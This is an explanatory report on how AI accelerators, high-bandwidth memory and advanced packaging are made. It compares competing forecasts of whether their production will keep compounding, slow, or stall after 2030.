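# Expansion of AI chip, packaging and memory production after 2030

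## How AI chips are made and what limits their number

An AI accelerator is a chip that performs the huge number of multiplications and additions that AI requires. Examples include Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Although sold as one chip, an accelerator is a package containing one or more processor dies (rectangles of silicon that each carry a circuit), several stacks of memory, and a layer of very fine wiring that connects them.

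Each AI chip package depends on three scarce inputs: leading-edge logic (processor dies made with the newest manufacturing processes), high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and advanced packaging, which joins the two. Very few companies supply them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) lists TSMC of Taiwan for the logic, SK hynix, Samsung and Micron for the memory, and TSMC again for the packaging. Observers disagree about how fast these companies can raise output after 2030. Some expect yearly output to keep compounding near its recent rate, some expect slower but steady growth, and others expect growth to nearly stop. Judging between these forecasts requires knowing how a chip is made and what is counted as "output".

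### From blank wafer to finished package

Nvidia's Rubin GPU, the example used here, has two compute dies, 336 billion transistors and up to 288 gigabytes of memory, according to the company. Kerravala (2026) reported in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that the largest cloud companies had brought Vera Rubin, the platform that pairs this GPU with Nvidia's Vera processor, into production in about a month.

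Nvidia designs the dies but owns no factory. Most chip designers work this way and hire a contract manufacturer, which at the leading edge nearly always means TSMC. Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) puts TSMC's share of the world's advanced chip manufacturing at 90% in 2024. Epoch AI, counting only the processes labelled 5 nm and below, works with a range of 85% to 95%. (The labels once gave the size of a chip's smallest feature in nanometres. Today they only name a generation.)

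TSMC makes chips from blank silicon wafers, discs 300 millimetres across, in a fab, a factory built around a cleanroom. Over thousands of steps, machines deposit thin layers of material on the wafer and remove parts of them. A lithography machine marks which parts to remove by shining light through a stencil, called a mask, onto a light-sensitive coating. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, counts about 70 such patterning layers on a 3 nm wafer in the March 2026 interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. Around 20 of them need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, from machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells.

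The lithography machine exposes a field of at most 26 by 33 millimetres at a time, which limits the size of a die. Rubin's compute dies are already at that limit, so Nvidia puts two of them in a package to get a bigger processor. The finished wafer is then tested and cut into dies. Epoch AI assumes that 50% to 85% of dies pass at advanced processes, with large dies passing less often because they are more likely to contain a defect.

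Other companies make the memory in other fabs, because the manufacturing processes for processors and memory are too different to combine on one piece of silicon. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make dies of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, and stack them vertically, twelve high in Rubin's case, with wires running down through the silicon. These stacks are called HBM, and their advantage is a wider connection to the processor. By Patel's figures, one stack of HBM4, the generation in Rubin, moves about 2.5 terabytes a second across 11 to 13 millimetres of the processor's edge. Ordinary DRAM along the same edge would move at most 128 gigabytes a second, about a twentieth as much. But HBM needs more silicon per bit. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, a SemiAnalysis report, estimate that it takes roughly three times the wafer area of ordinary DRAM, and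 that HBM4 could bring the ratio close to four.

Packaging connects the processor to its memory. More than a thousand wires run between the processor and one stack of HBM3E, the generation before Rubin's, according to SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall*, and a normal circuit board cannot hold wiring that dense. TSMC uses a method called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), which places the logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin wiring layer that is itself made from a wafer, and then mounts the assembly on a base. The packaging companies ASE and Amkor have taken on some of this work, and Intel has its own method. When this last step fails, the company scraps the logic die, the memory and the interposer.

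Epoch AI assumes that an accelerator is sold about ten weeks after its logic wafer is completed, with most of that time spent on package assembly and testing. This delay matters when counting a single quarter's chips, but for the years after 2030 the relevant delay is the lead time between a decision to add capacity and the first output from it. Patel estimates that building a fab alone takes two to three years.

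### Why the scarcest input sets the total

An AI accelerator needs logic dies, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and packaging to join them, so the input in shortest supply limits how many accelerators the industry can finish in a year. If there were enough logic dies for 10 million accelerators, enough memory for 8 million and enough packaging capacity for 9 million, the industry could finish 8 million. Producing 50% more logic dies would not raise that total, and producing 50% more memory would raise it by only 1 million, because packaging would then be the limit.

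The bottleneck in AI chip production has shifted about once a year, starting with packaging. Tom's Hardware's *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain* reports that in early 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said packaging capacity had quadrupled in under two years but was still a bottleneck. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon were using 98% to 99% of CoWoS supply that winter. TSMC then raised CoWoS capacity from about 39,000 wafers per month at the end of 2024 to about 66,000 a year later. Memory became the next bottleneck, with the same four companies using 97% of supply by the last quarter of 2025.

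Logic was the looser constraint in those two years. Phones and PCs used most of the leading-edge wafers, and an AI company could outbid their makers for existing capacity without needing a new fab. By March 2026 that had changed too, and Chiam and colleagues ranked TSMC's 3 nm wafers as the main limit, followed by memory, with packaging easing. Two months later, Epoch AI still expected the memory shortage to last through 2027 and logic supply to tighten over the next few years. The two accounts differ mainly in emphasis. Epoch AI's data stop at the end of 2025, before the main accelerator families all converged on the 3 nm process in 2026.

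That convergence is one reason the scarcest input keeps changing. The mix of inputs a chip needs changes faster than the factories that supply them. Memory needs also change between chips. Nvidia's H200 carries 141 gigabytes of HBM and its later B300 carries 288, so a designer who moves from one to the other doubles the demand for HBM without making more chips. Policy can also shift the balance, as when American export controls cut off most Chinese purchases of HBM from the end of 2024 and left more for American designers. Lead times differ between inputs too. Packaging is much simpler than chip fabrication, so its suppliers can respond sooner. Lithography machines have the longest lead times, and Patel expects them to set the limit by 2028 or 2029.

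Suppliers also plan around one another's capacity. Chiam and colleagues point out that TSMC has no reason to build packaging lines for wafers that will not be made, and that it plans CoWoS capacity with the 3 nm shortage in mind. Modest growth in one input may therefore reflect a limit elsewhere, so it is weak evidence that the input could not have grown faster.

Designers can change the mix of inputs somewhat. For example, they could replace HBM with ordinary DRAM and get about four times as many bits from each memory wafer. Patel doubts that many will, because the processor would then spend much of its time waiting for data. As long as such substitutions reduce performance this much, accelerator output cannot grow much faster over a decade than the slowest-growing input.

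On TSMC's October 2026 results call, its chairman, C.C. Wei, said demand still far exceeded supply (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). He could not tell whether the gap would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their requests while TSMC expanded.

### Output, growth and the stock of chips in use

Chip forecasts often mix up three quantities. Yearly output is the number of accelerators, or gigawatts of them, that the industry makes in a year. The growth rate is the percentage by which output exceeds the previous year's. The stock is all the accelerators still running in data centres, regardless of when they were made. Yearly output can rise by larger and larger amounts even as its growth rate falls. For example, going from 10 to 20 gigawatts a year is 100% growth and adds 10 gigawatts to yearly output, while going from 100 to 125 is 25% growth and adds 25.

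The stock of working chips can keep growing after output stops growing. In the invented example below, output doubles twice and then stays flat, and every chip lasts five years.

| Year | Output (GW) | Growth in output | Stock at year's end (GW) | Growth in stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | – | 10 | – |
| 2 | 20 | 100% | 30 | 200% |
| 3 | 40 | 100% | 70 | 133% |
| 4 | 40 | 0% | 110 | 57% |
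| 5 | 40 | 0% | 150 | 36% |
| 6 | 40 | 0% | 180 | 20% |
| 7 | 40 | 0% | 200 | 11% |
| 8 | 40 | 0% | 200 | 0% |

The stock of chips in use almost triples after output stops growing. It levels off only when as many chips are retired each year as are made. Its size is then yearly output times the working life of a chip, here 40 × 5 = 200. With a working life of eight years, it would level off at 320.

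A chip's working life is uncertain. Five years is a common accounting assumption, but sceptics of AI spending have argued for three or less, because better chips quickly make old ones worthless. Patel reports the opposite for Nvidia's H100, a chip two generations older than Rubin. It costs about $1.40 an hour to own and run over five years, and some AI companies were signing new contracts for it at up to $2.40 an hour when the machines were already about two years old. Patel attributes this to a shortage of new chips. If buyers could have as many as they liked, the H100's rental price would fall towards $0.70 an hour. A plateau in chip production would therefore probably lengthen the life of the chips already installed, and the stock would keep rising for longer than the table shows.

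### Three factors behind computing power

Counting chips leaves out how good they are. For computing power, a simple identity keeps the sources of growth apart:

*yearly computing power produced = wafers made × share of wafers going to AI × computing power per wafer*

The last factor, computing power per wafer, depends on how many dies fit on the wafer, how many of them work, how many survive packaging, and how much arithmetic each finished chip can do. The growth factors multiply, so total computing power can grow much faster than wafer production. If wafer production grows by 20%, the AI share by 50% and computing power per wafer by 30%, the total grows by a factor of 1.2 × 1.5 × 1.3, or 2.34.

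Real figures show the same pattern. Epoch AI's estimates imply that TSMC made about 2.2 million wafers at 3 nm and 5 nm in 2024 and 3.4 million in 2025, a factor of 1.5. The four big designers' share of them rose from about 7% to 10%, a factor of 1.4. Together, these increases gave AI 2.2 times as many wafers, not counting any improvement in the chips. The wafer counts are inferred from TSMC's revenue and an assumed price per wafer, and SemiAnalysis's counts for 3 nm in 2025 are somewhat lower, so the factors are accurate to about one decimal place.

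Only the first factor reflects new capacity, and even it can rise a little without construction. Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to run its 3 nm lines above their nominal capacity in the second half of 2026. The AI share cannot exceed 100%. Computing power per wafer depends on chip design and process technology, and any forecast has to assume a rate of change for it. The identity also works for memory, with DRAM wafers in place of logic wafers. In a given year, the scarcest input sets the limit, so the identity should be applied to that input.

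AI companies announce their plans in gigawatts, so relating those plans to wafer production requires a conversion rate. Patel estimated in March 2026 that a gigawatt of Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 of DRAM, or roughly three memory wafers for every 3 nm wafer. This is one analyst's figure for one generation of chips, but it can be roughly checked. Chiam and colleagues calculate that about 109,000 wafers at 3 nm, a quarter of what smartphones were due to use in 2026, would make about 0.7 million Rubin GPUs. At that rate, 55,000 wafers make about 350,000 GPUs, which leaves a little under 3 kilowatts per GPU, including its share of the servers, networking and cooling. That is plausible, given that Stanford University puts a rack of 72 GPUs of the previous generation at 120 kilowatts, or about 1.7 kilowatts per GPU. But Chiam and colleagues work at Patel's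 firm, so the agreement shows consistency more than independent confirmation.

TSMC made about 1.3 million 3 nm wafers in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. At Patel's rate, that would be enough for about 23 gigawatts of Rubin systems. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wants a gigawatt a week by 2030 for his company alone. At the same rate, this would take 2.9 million 3 nm wafers a year, more than twice TSMC's 2025 output, and 8.8 million DRAM wafers. Later chips will need a different mix of wafers. Rubin Ultra, due in 2027, carries about four times as much HBM per package as Rubin, and the 3 nm figure will stop applying as accelerators move to 2 nm.

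## The case that output keeps compounding

The optimistic view is that chip supply will keep growing if buyers keep paying. The reasoning is clearest in Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 study that Google DeepMind commissioned. The study examined what had caused the recent trend in each input to AI development, and assumed the trend would continue unless it found a clear reason why not. It concluded that computing power could keep growing exponentially until 2030 as long as investment kept growing, with the total installed in leading AI chips multiplying by about 2.3 a year. It also listed supply bottlenecks, including chips, among the most credible causes of a slowdown, along with a change in investor sentiment and tight regulation.

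Growth is exponential when each year's increase is proportional to the existing amount, and AI has a plausible mechanism for this. AI companies rent chips, sell what the chips produce, and use the revenue and the funding it attracts to rent more. *AI in 2030* assumed that the leading developers' revenue would keep growing two- to threefold a year. Demand grew faster than that in 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter alone.

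### What buyers could pay to relieve a bottleneck

By Patel's estimate, a gigawatt of data centre costs about $50 billion. Making the chips for it within a year takes about three and a half EUV tools, which cost $1.2 billion, or 2.4% of the total. If ASML doubled its prices and everyone down the supply chain passed the increase on, the gigawatt would cost about 2% more. That overstates the increase, because the calculation charges the tools' full price to the first year's output, and they make chips for about ten years. A buyer who expects to profit from the data centre would hardly notice the difference, so there is a lot of money available to anyone who can supply more tools.

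Plenty of evidence shows that buyers will pay to get supply ahead of others. Some customers offered double the regular price to secure supply in 2026, according to IFP, an American think tank. Patel reports that Nvidia won most of TSMC's 3 nm capacity by ordering earlier than Google or Amazon, on terms that did not let it cancel.

Memory is the best example of supply responding to price. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building fabs. AI demand then drove prices up, and by Patel's account the companies began building new fabs three to six months later. The response is still slow to add capacity, since he expects no meaningful new space for equipment before late 2027 or 2028.

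The argument has a gap, though, because high prices encourage a supplier to expand only if the supplier receives them. Nvidia and the memory makers have raised their margins, but according to Patel, ASML has never raised the price of a tool by more than the tool improved. Most of the profit from the shortage therefore goes to companies that do not make the scarcest equipment. As a way around this, Patel suggests that an investor could pay ASML $1 billion for the right to buy ten EUV tools in two years, then sell that right to a chipmaker once the shortage became obvious. ASML might at least learn from such a deal how much demand to expect, but Patel doubts that it would agree to one.

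### Whether money can shorten the wait

The usual reply is that more money cannot shorten some lead times. Patel thinks fewer than a thousand people at the German company Zeiss make the optics for EUV tools, and nobody can train more quickly. More than ten thousand suppliers contribute to each tool. He expects ASML to make only slightly more than 100 tools a year by 2030, even if it expands aggressively and however much a gigawatt is worth to its owner.

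Defenders of the compounding view can answer that lead times delay growth but don't cap it. A supplier who needs four years to expand can still keep up with rising demand by starting four years early. To do that, it has to believe the forecast, and Patel's account suggests that disbelief is a large part of the problem. He says the AI companies ask for a certain amount, Nvidia plans for a little less, and the companies further up the chain plan for less again, in some cases half. If four companies in a row each planned for 90% of what their customer wanted, the last would build for 66% of the original demand. On this reading, today's modest expansion plans reflect caution, and suppliers will revise them as the orders keep coming. The industry's history of booms and busts gives suppliers reason to be cautious, but caution is easier to change than a physical limit.

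Defenders also point out that the industry has worked around supposed hard limits on AI computing before. When electricity grids could not connect data centres fast enough, for example, companies installed their own gas turbines. In his interview with Dylan Patel, Dwarkesh Patel asked whether chipmakers could similarly make AI chips in older 7 nm fabs, which need far less EUV equipment. Dylan Patel agreed that this might happen if computing power became valuable enough, but he thinks the chips would lag newer ones by much more than the difference in arithmetic speed. Large models run on many chips at once, and data moves far more slowly between chips than within one. At a typical speed of response, he says, Nvidia's Blackwell generation runs some large models about 20 times as fast as the earlier Hopper generation, though its arithmetic is only two or three times as fast. Designers could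 bring some, but not all, of these improvements to 7 nm chips.

Other workarounds are smaller or further off. Running chips at twice the power per square millimetre, with more elaborate cooling, might get 20% more work from the same silicon. Memory makers plan to stack DRAM cells vertically around the end of the decade or early in the next. This would yield many more bits for each pass through an EUV tool, but they would have to re-equip their fabs first.

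These answers are more convincing for the years after 2030 than for those before. An order placed in 2027 can do little to raise output in 2028, but it leaves time to build fabs, expand toolmaking capacity and train specialists by 2032.

### Epoch AI's 2024 projection and the record since

The most detailed attempt to quantify this view is a 2024 Epoch AI study of whether the computing power used to train the largest models could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. The study measured chips in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100.

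The researchers began with the expected growth in supply of packaging and HBM, which were then the two scarcest inputs. TSMC intended to raise packaging capacity by 60% a year through 2026, and one analyst firm expected HBM output to grow by 45% a year. They compared these figures with sales forecasts. TSMC expected demand for AI servers to grow by 50% a year, which the researchers lowered to about 35% growth in the number of chips because prices were rising. A forecast from AMD implied growth of about 60%. The researchers settled on a range of 30% to 100% for annual growth in GPU die production.

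They then checked whether there would be enough wafers. Between 2014 and 2023, TSMC's capital spending had grown by 15% a year and its wafer capacity by 8%. Allowing for faster investment, they assumed leading-edge wafer production would grow by 5% to 20% a year and about a fifth of those wafers would become data centre GPUs. Finally, to estimate how much of the world's stock a single developer could use for one training run, they assumed the developer would own 10% to 40% of all the chips and use about 80% of its share for training.

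The central estimate was 100 million H100-equivalents for one training run, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. If TSMC gave all its capacity at 5 nm and below to GPUs, available computing power would be about ten times greater. These estimates depended on developers' willingness to spend hundreds of billions of dollars, which the analysis did not forecast.

The central figure covers one developer's training chips, so the world's total would have to be much larger. If the developer owned a quarter of all chips, 100 million for training would imply about 500 million worldwide. Epoch AI later estimated that companies had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025. To reach 500 million by the end of 2030, the stock would have to grow by a factor of 1.9 each year, or 2.2 to get there by the start of 2030.

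So far, growth has been faster than that. By Epoch AI's count, the new computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about six times in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips appear in the sales figures. Total computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page. Shipments of Google's TPUs, measured by computing power, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

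Wafer production has also grown faster than projected. Epoch AI's estimates for TSMC's 3 nm and 5 nm processes imply growth of about 50% in 2025, whereas Epoch had assumed 5% to 20%. This is only one year of growth, based on rough wafer counts, but it supports the claim that chipmakers expand faster when customers pay more.

The projection was less accurate about the bottleneck. In 2024 the researchers thought wafers were unlikely to be the main limit, but by March 2026 analysts ranked 3 nm wafers as the top constraint. The researchers had considered it plausible that AI companies would outbid phone makers for most of TSMC's best capacity, but left this out of their main estimate. Some of the growth since 2024 has come from this one-off shift of capacity from phones to AI.

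### What other forecasters expect up to 2030

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a panel of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reaches a similar conclusion. It judges that constraints on chip production are significant but unlikely to stop AI from scaling at current rates before 2030 if investment continues, partly because the largest companies can take a bigger share of existing chips. It also notes that a new fab takes three to five years to build.

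The computing power used to train the largest models can keep growing quickly for some years even if the world's chip output does not, because the companies training them can take a larger share of the total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. In its illustration, two companies that start with a fifth of the total and expand their computing power a third faster each year than the world as a whole would hold about 80% of it within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as production. A forecast that AI scaling will continue to 2030 is therefore weaker evidence of growth in chip production than it first appears, and it gives no reason to expect scaling to continue afterwards.

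Suppliers' forecasts bear more directly on output, and they have been rising. In May 2026 TSMC raised its forecast for the world's chip market in 2030 from $1 trillion to more than $1.5 trillion (Lee, 2026, *TSMC says global chip market to hit $1.5 trillion by 2030*). It expected AI and high-performance computing to make up 55% of that, or about $825 billion. The company also said it had been adding capacity faster in 2025 and 2026, with nine phases of fabs and packaging plants planned for 2026. It set a target of 70% annual growth in its newest processes to 2028.

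Defenders of the compounding view predict revisions like this, but this one falls well short of their forecast. If chips account for only half of the $50 billion cost of a gigawatt, $825 billion would buy about 33 gigawatts of chips a year. By comparison, Patel expects American data centres alone to add roughly 20 gigawatts in 2026. The same money would buy more if chips became cheaper, and a market forecast measures sales, not factory capacity. Even so, TSMC seems to be planning for a much larger market than before, but not for one that keeps growing at recent rates.

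### What the view predicts for 2031 to 2035

None of these forecasts extends past 2030, so predicting later years requires extrapolating the trend. If AI chip production grew by 30% a year, the bottom of Epoch AI's 2024 range, yearly output in 2035 would be 3.7 times that of 2030. At 100% a year, the top of the range, it would be 32 times as large.

Today's economy could not support the upper part of that range for long. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, and Epoch AI expects total spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world's yearly economic output. Another nine years of 70% growth would bring it to about $119 trillion in 2035, more than the world economy produces in a year today. Epoch AI accepts that such growth can last only if AI makes the economy grow dramatically faster. Those who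 expect AI to automate most work consider this possible. *AI in 2030* cites a simplified economic model in which AI able to do all work tasks would justify investing more than a tenth of world output. Until 2030, growth depends on buyers spending a rising share of their profits and borrowing more, but in the 2030s it would depend on a much more demanding condition, an economic transformation large enough to pay for the chips.

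*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), a paper about how many AI minds future hardware could run, includes some of the few scenarios that extend past 2030. In one, chip production capacity reaches ten times its current level by 2032. In another, it grows 25-fold over a decade, an average of 38% a year, and then levels off. In a third scenario, it grows 50-fold. These are assumptions chosen to show a range of outcomes, and the paper doesn't cover the tools or factories that such growth would require.

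Patel, who tracks individual fabs and tool orders, thinks toolmakers and chipmakers may catch up with demand by 2035. He adds that estimates so far ahead have very large margins of error, because his firm relies on land purchases, permits and equipment orders, and hardly any of these exist yet for the mid-2030s.

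## The case that growth slows, and the case that it stops

Critics of the compounding view make two arguments. Some say that factories and toolmakers can't expand fast enough, so growth in output will settle at a lower rate however much buyers offer. In that case, every production line would be full and chips would stay expensive. Others say that buyers will run short of money, so orders will stop growing or fall. Chipmakers would then have idle lines and cut their prices. A 2025 exchange on the online forum LessWrong contains a clear version of each argument.

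### Dean's estimate from chip production

The exchange began with a post by Vladimir Nesov, a regular writer on the forum. Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, estimated from costs how fast the largest systems for training AI models could grow. A commenter with the username romeo suggested starting from chip production instead. This was Romeo Dean, who had just published a forecast of computing power for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. For the next three years he multiplied three yearly growth factors:

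*1.35 (computing power per unit of chip area) × 1.65 (AI chip area produced) × 1.5 (share of those chips that one leading developer uses) ≈ 3.4*

The exact product is 3.34. Nesov had arrived at 3.55 by comparing the system that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with one planned for 2026.

Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, took the factor of 1.35 from the historical trend in chip performance. He based the factor of 1.65 on packaging and HBM, which he expected to be the scarcest inputs until the end of 2027. He assumed that suppliers would double their raw capacity for both each year, then divided by 1.2 because newer packages and taller memory stacks are harder to make. He did not expect wafers to be a limit before the end of 2027. AI accelerators had used at most 3% of TSMC's 5 nm and 3 nm lines in 2023, and some of those lines were reportedly running at as little as 70% of capacity.

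Dean estimated the growth of TSMC's capacity on those lines at only about 15% a year. AI chip production could therefore grow by 65% a year only by taking over idle lines and lines that had served other products. AI's share of the lines had to rise by about 43% a year (1.65 / 1.15 ≈ 1.43).

That cannot continue once AI has most of the capacity. From then on, AI chip production grows only as fast as total fab capacity. One developer's share of the chips must also eventually stop rising, which reduces the factor of 1.5 to 1. In the comments, Dean expected growth in chip production to drop to between 1.2 and 1.4, and chose 1.3 as his median. He reduced the performance factor to 1.2 because he expected progress in shrinking transistors to slow. Multiplying 1.3 by 1.2 gives about 1.55.

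Even this slower rate requires fabs to expand about twice as fast as the 15% Dean started from. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC's 3 nm and 5 nm output grew faster than that in 2025, by about 50%, but Dean's figure has to hold for many years and from a much larger base. He thought both factors could easily be 1.2, which would give 1.44, and that 1.3 might be too high for production after 2035.

### The same total from the money side

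Nesov assumed in the post that spending on the largest systems would eventually stop growing, leaving only the improvement in computing power per dollar, a factor of about 1.4 a year. Dean objected that assuming no growth in spending was too pessimistic. Nesov then compared AI with the dot-com boom, whose largest investment projects cost $19 billion to $26 billion in today's money. Twenty-five years later, the biggest technology companies could afford about $80 billion a year, three to four times as much. By analogy, Nesov guessed that the largest training system might cost $840 billion in 2050, against $140 billion in 2028. That sixfold rise over 22 years is a factor of about 1.1 a year, which, multiplied by 1.4, again gives growth in computing power of about 1.55 times a year.

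The match is weaker evidence than two independent estimates would be, because Nesov raised his investment factor from 1 to 1.1 during the conversation, after seeing Dean's number. The estimates also differ in scope, since Dean's covers all AI chips and Nesov's covers the largest system a single company could pay for. Nesov said he had no clear picture of the supply side.

A third estimate has the same total. In *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours updated in October 2026, Benjamin Todd estimates that AI chips now use around half of TSMC's most advanced capacity. After one more doubling, further growth would require new fabs, and therefore more of ASML's machines. He thinks ASML, even at full capacity, might support growth of only 20% a year in world chip production from 2029. With chips improving by 30% a year, computing power would grow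 by a little over 50% a year.

Dean has production growing by 30% a year and chips improving by 20%, while Todd has production growing by 20% and chips improving by 30%. This difference hardly matters for forecasting AI capabilities, but it matters a great deal for the number of chips, since after five years Dean's rate multiplies yearly output by 3.7 and Todd's by 2.5. Dean's 30% is also the bottom of the range that Epoch AI projected in 2024 for growth up to 2030, so the most cautious version of the compounding view gives the same forecast as a fairly hopeful version of the slowing view.

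Todd now sees less room for growth in AI chip production than he did in the first version of his article. In *The case for AGI by 2030*, published in 2025, he wrote that TSMC could comfortably make five times as many AI chips, but that fifty times would be a huge challenge. He does not treat the ASML limit as final. TSMC has spent only about $150 billion on plants and equipment over the last five years, and he thinks AI revenue in the trillions could raise that spending dramatically.

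### Why longer lead times slow growth

Defenders of compounding reply that suppliers can offset a long lead time by starting early. Edelman and Ho of Epoch AI (2025), in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, explain that investors might not fund an early start, because nobody knows what a thousandfold increase in computing power would earn and it would cost at least a thousand times as much. Investors therefore prefer to scale up by perhaps ten times, put the result on the market, and check the returns before paying for the next step.

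Each step in expanding an AI developer's computing capacity takes longer than the one before. Renting chips takes almost no time, and buying tens of thousands takes about half a year. Building a new data centre takes one to two years. When a single developer has around $30 billion of computing equipment, chipmakers have to upgrade existing fabs substantially, which takes about two years because the tools alone take 12 to 18 months to arrive. At $300 billion, chipmakers need new fabs, for which Edelman and Ho allow four to five years, including permits.

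Growth slows if investors have to wait longer for results before each increase in spending. If they multiply their spending by ten each round, it grows on average by a factor of 2.2 a year when a round takes three years, and by 1.6 when a round takes five. Edelman and Ho estimate that each tenfold increase adds around a year to the lead time. OpenAI had over $15 billion of computing equipment in 2025, and the value of that equipment was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but with the growing delays it would take until about 2035. Average growth over the decade would then be a factor of about 1.5 a year, close to the figures of Dean, Nesov and Todd. But this is growth in the value of one company's equipment, so it is weaker evidence of how many chips the whole industry makes.

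The weak point is the assumption that investors wait for sales. Edelman and Ho accept that investors might learn to judge future returns from test results instead, and that companies can shorten lead times. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, and a company can start on permits before it has the money to build. Edelman and Ho think the added delay could be as little as four months per tenfold increase. But they left out the time needed to train enough workers, which could make it longer.

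The argument is also less clear about the years after 2030. A new fab is the slowest item on the list, but building ten at once need not take longer than building one, unless tools or builders run short. Lead times might therefore stop lengthening at around five years, and the growth rate would then hold steady instead of falling further.

### Nesov's case that spending stops growing

Output still grows in the accounts of Dean, Todd, Edelman and Ho. The case for a much sharper stop rests on the cost of the largest systems. Nesov calculated that a training system with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips cost $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024, and that the successor planned at Abilene in Texas for 2026 would cost $22 billion to $28 billion. The cost would therefore grow by a factor of about 2.35 a year. At that pace the largest system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which he called borderline plausible,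 and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought probably could not happen unless AI had become far more capable. He concluded that funding could not sustain the pace beyond about 2029 without "a transformative commercial success".

After that, the computing power of the largest systems would grow only as fast as the amount of computing power a dollar buys. Between 2022 and 2028 it would have grown about 2,000-fold. At a growth rate of 1.4 times a year, the next 2,000-fold increase would take another 22 years.

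The slowdown would affect chip production more than computing power, because an improvement by a factor of 1.4 a year can come mostly from better chips, with hardly any increase in their number. Nesov doubted that silicon itself would get cheaper, because wafers are becoming more complicated to make. If wafer prices and total spending both stay flat, buyers get the same number of wafers every year and output stops growing. Dean was more hopeful, expecting falling manufacturing costs and lower profit margins at Nvidia to give buyers about 10% more chip area per dollar each year. Much of that would be a one-off gain, though. Nesov calculated that removing all the avoidable margin on chips would save less than three of the 22 years.

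He predicted "wailing and gnashing of teeth" in the early 2030s, with many AI companies and cloud providers bankrupt or irrelevant, followed by faster growth in spending from a lower base. His factor of 1.1 is an average over the fall and the recovery, so it is a poor guide to any particular five years. He did not say how deep the fall would be. As a hypothetical example, if chip output fell by 40% in 2031, stayed there for a year, and then grew by 30% a year, it would be only about 1.3 times its 2030 level in 2035, compared with 3.7 times if it had grown by 30% every year.

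Nesov was describing a world in which AI brings no transformative advance before 2045, which he did not particularly expect but thought nobody could confidently rule out. His ceiling also applies only to the cost of one training system. Most AI chips do other work, such as answering users, and Nesov accepted that wider adoption alone could keep total spending growing for many years. His argument leads to a plateau in chip production only if the disappointment spreads from the largest training projects to all other uses of AI chips.

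### How the 2025 assumptions fared in 2026

Revenue has grown faster than these forecasters assumed. Dean expected the leading AI company to reach annualised revenue of $50 billion by the end of 2026. Anthropic had passed $47 billion by May, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). 80,000 Hours estimates that total frontier AI revenue was about $100 billion a year in autumn 2026. It also finds that growth accelerated from 3-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and 5.5-fold in 2026 up to the end of September.

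Spending has also exceeded the forecasts. Nesov assumed that one of the largest technology companies could afford about $80 billion a year. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's CFO Reveals the Compute Gamble That Could Sink Any AI Company* (2026) reports that Google's parent Alphabet planned capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion for 2026. Dean expected the world to spend $600 billion on AI data centres in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, but the total was already approaching $1 trillion in 2026. Suppliers have made commitments too, and by May Nvidia had promised to buy $119 billion of supplies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *This Proves The AI Boom Will Last Through 2027* (2026).

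Nesov's $140 billion system for 2028 therefore no longer looks borderline, since one company now spends more than that in a year. The $770 billion system for 2030 is harder to judge. Nesov assumed that a training system could take up two years of a company's capital spending, so this one would cost about $385 billion a year. If frontier revenue only doubled each year from now on, it would reach $1.6 trillion in the autumn of 2030. An industry with that revenue could pay for the system, but it would be a heavy expense for any one company.

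Spending on AI chips and data centres is around ten times frontier AI revenue. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because many of the chips serve search, advertising and other cloud customers, and all of them last for several years. But the faster spending grows, the sooner it reaches the limit of what the economy can support. At the cloud companies' recent pace of 70% a year, it would pass 4% of today's world output in 2029. Nesov underestimated how much companies could spend in the 2020s, but he may still be roughly right about when that growth has to slow.

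Opinions differ on whether lenders are already becoming a constraint. Epoch AI found that investors had provided nearly $50 billion of debt for a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, and concluded that financing is unlikely to be the limit in the near term. The Information, a technology news outlet, wrote that capital is emerging as the main bottleneck, because the data centres projected for 2030 could need close to $7 trillion. Epoch AI's evidence comes from one unusually successful company, and larger companies guarantee much of the debt. Still, lenders arranged much of this money before Anthropic's revenue jumped, which is evidence against the assumption that investors wait for returns before paying for the next step.

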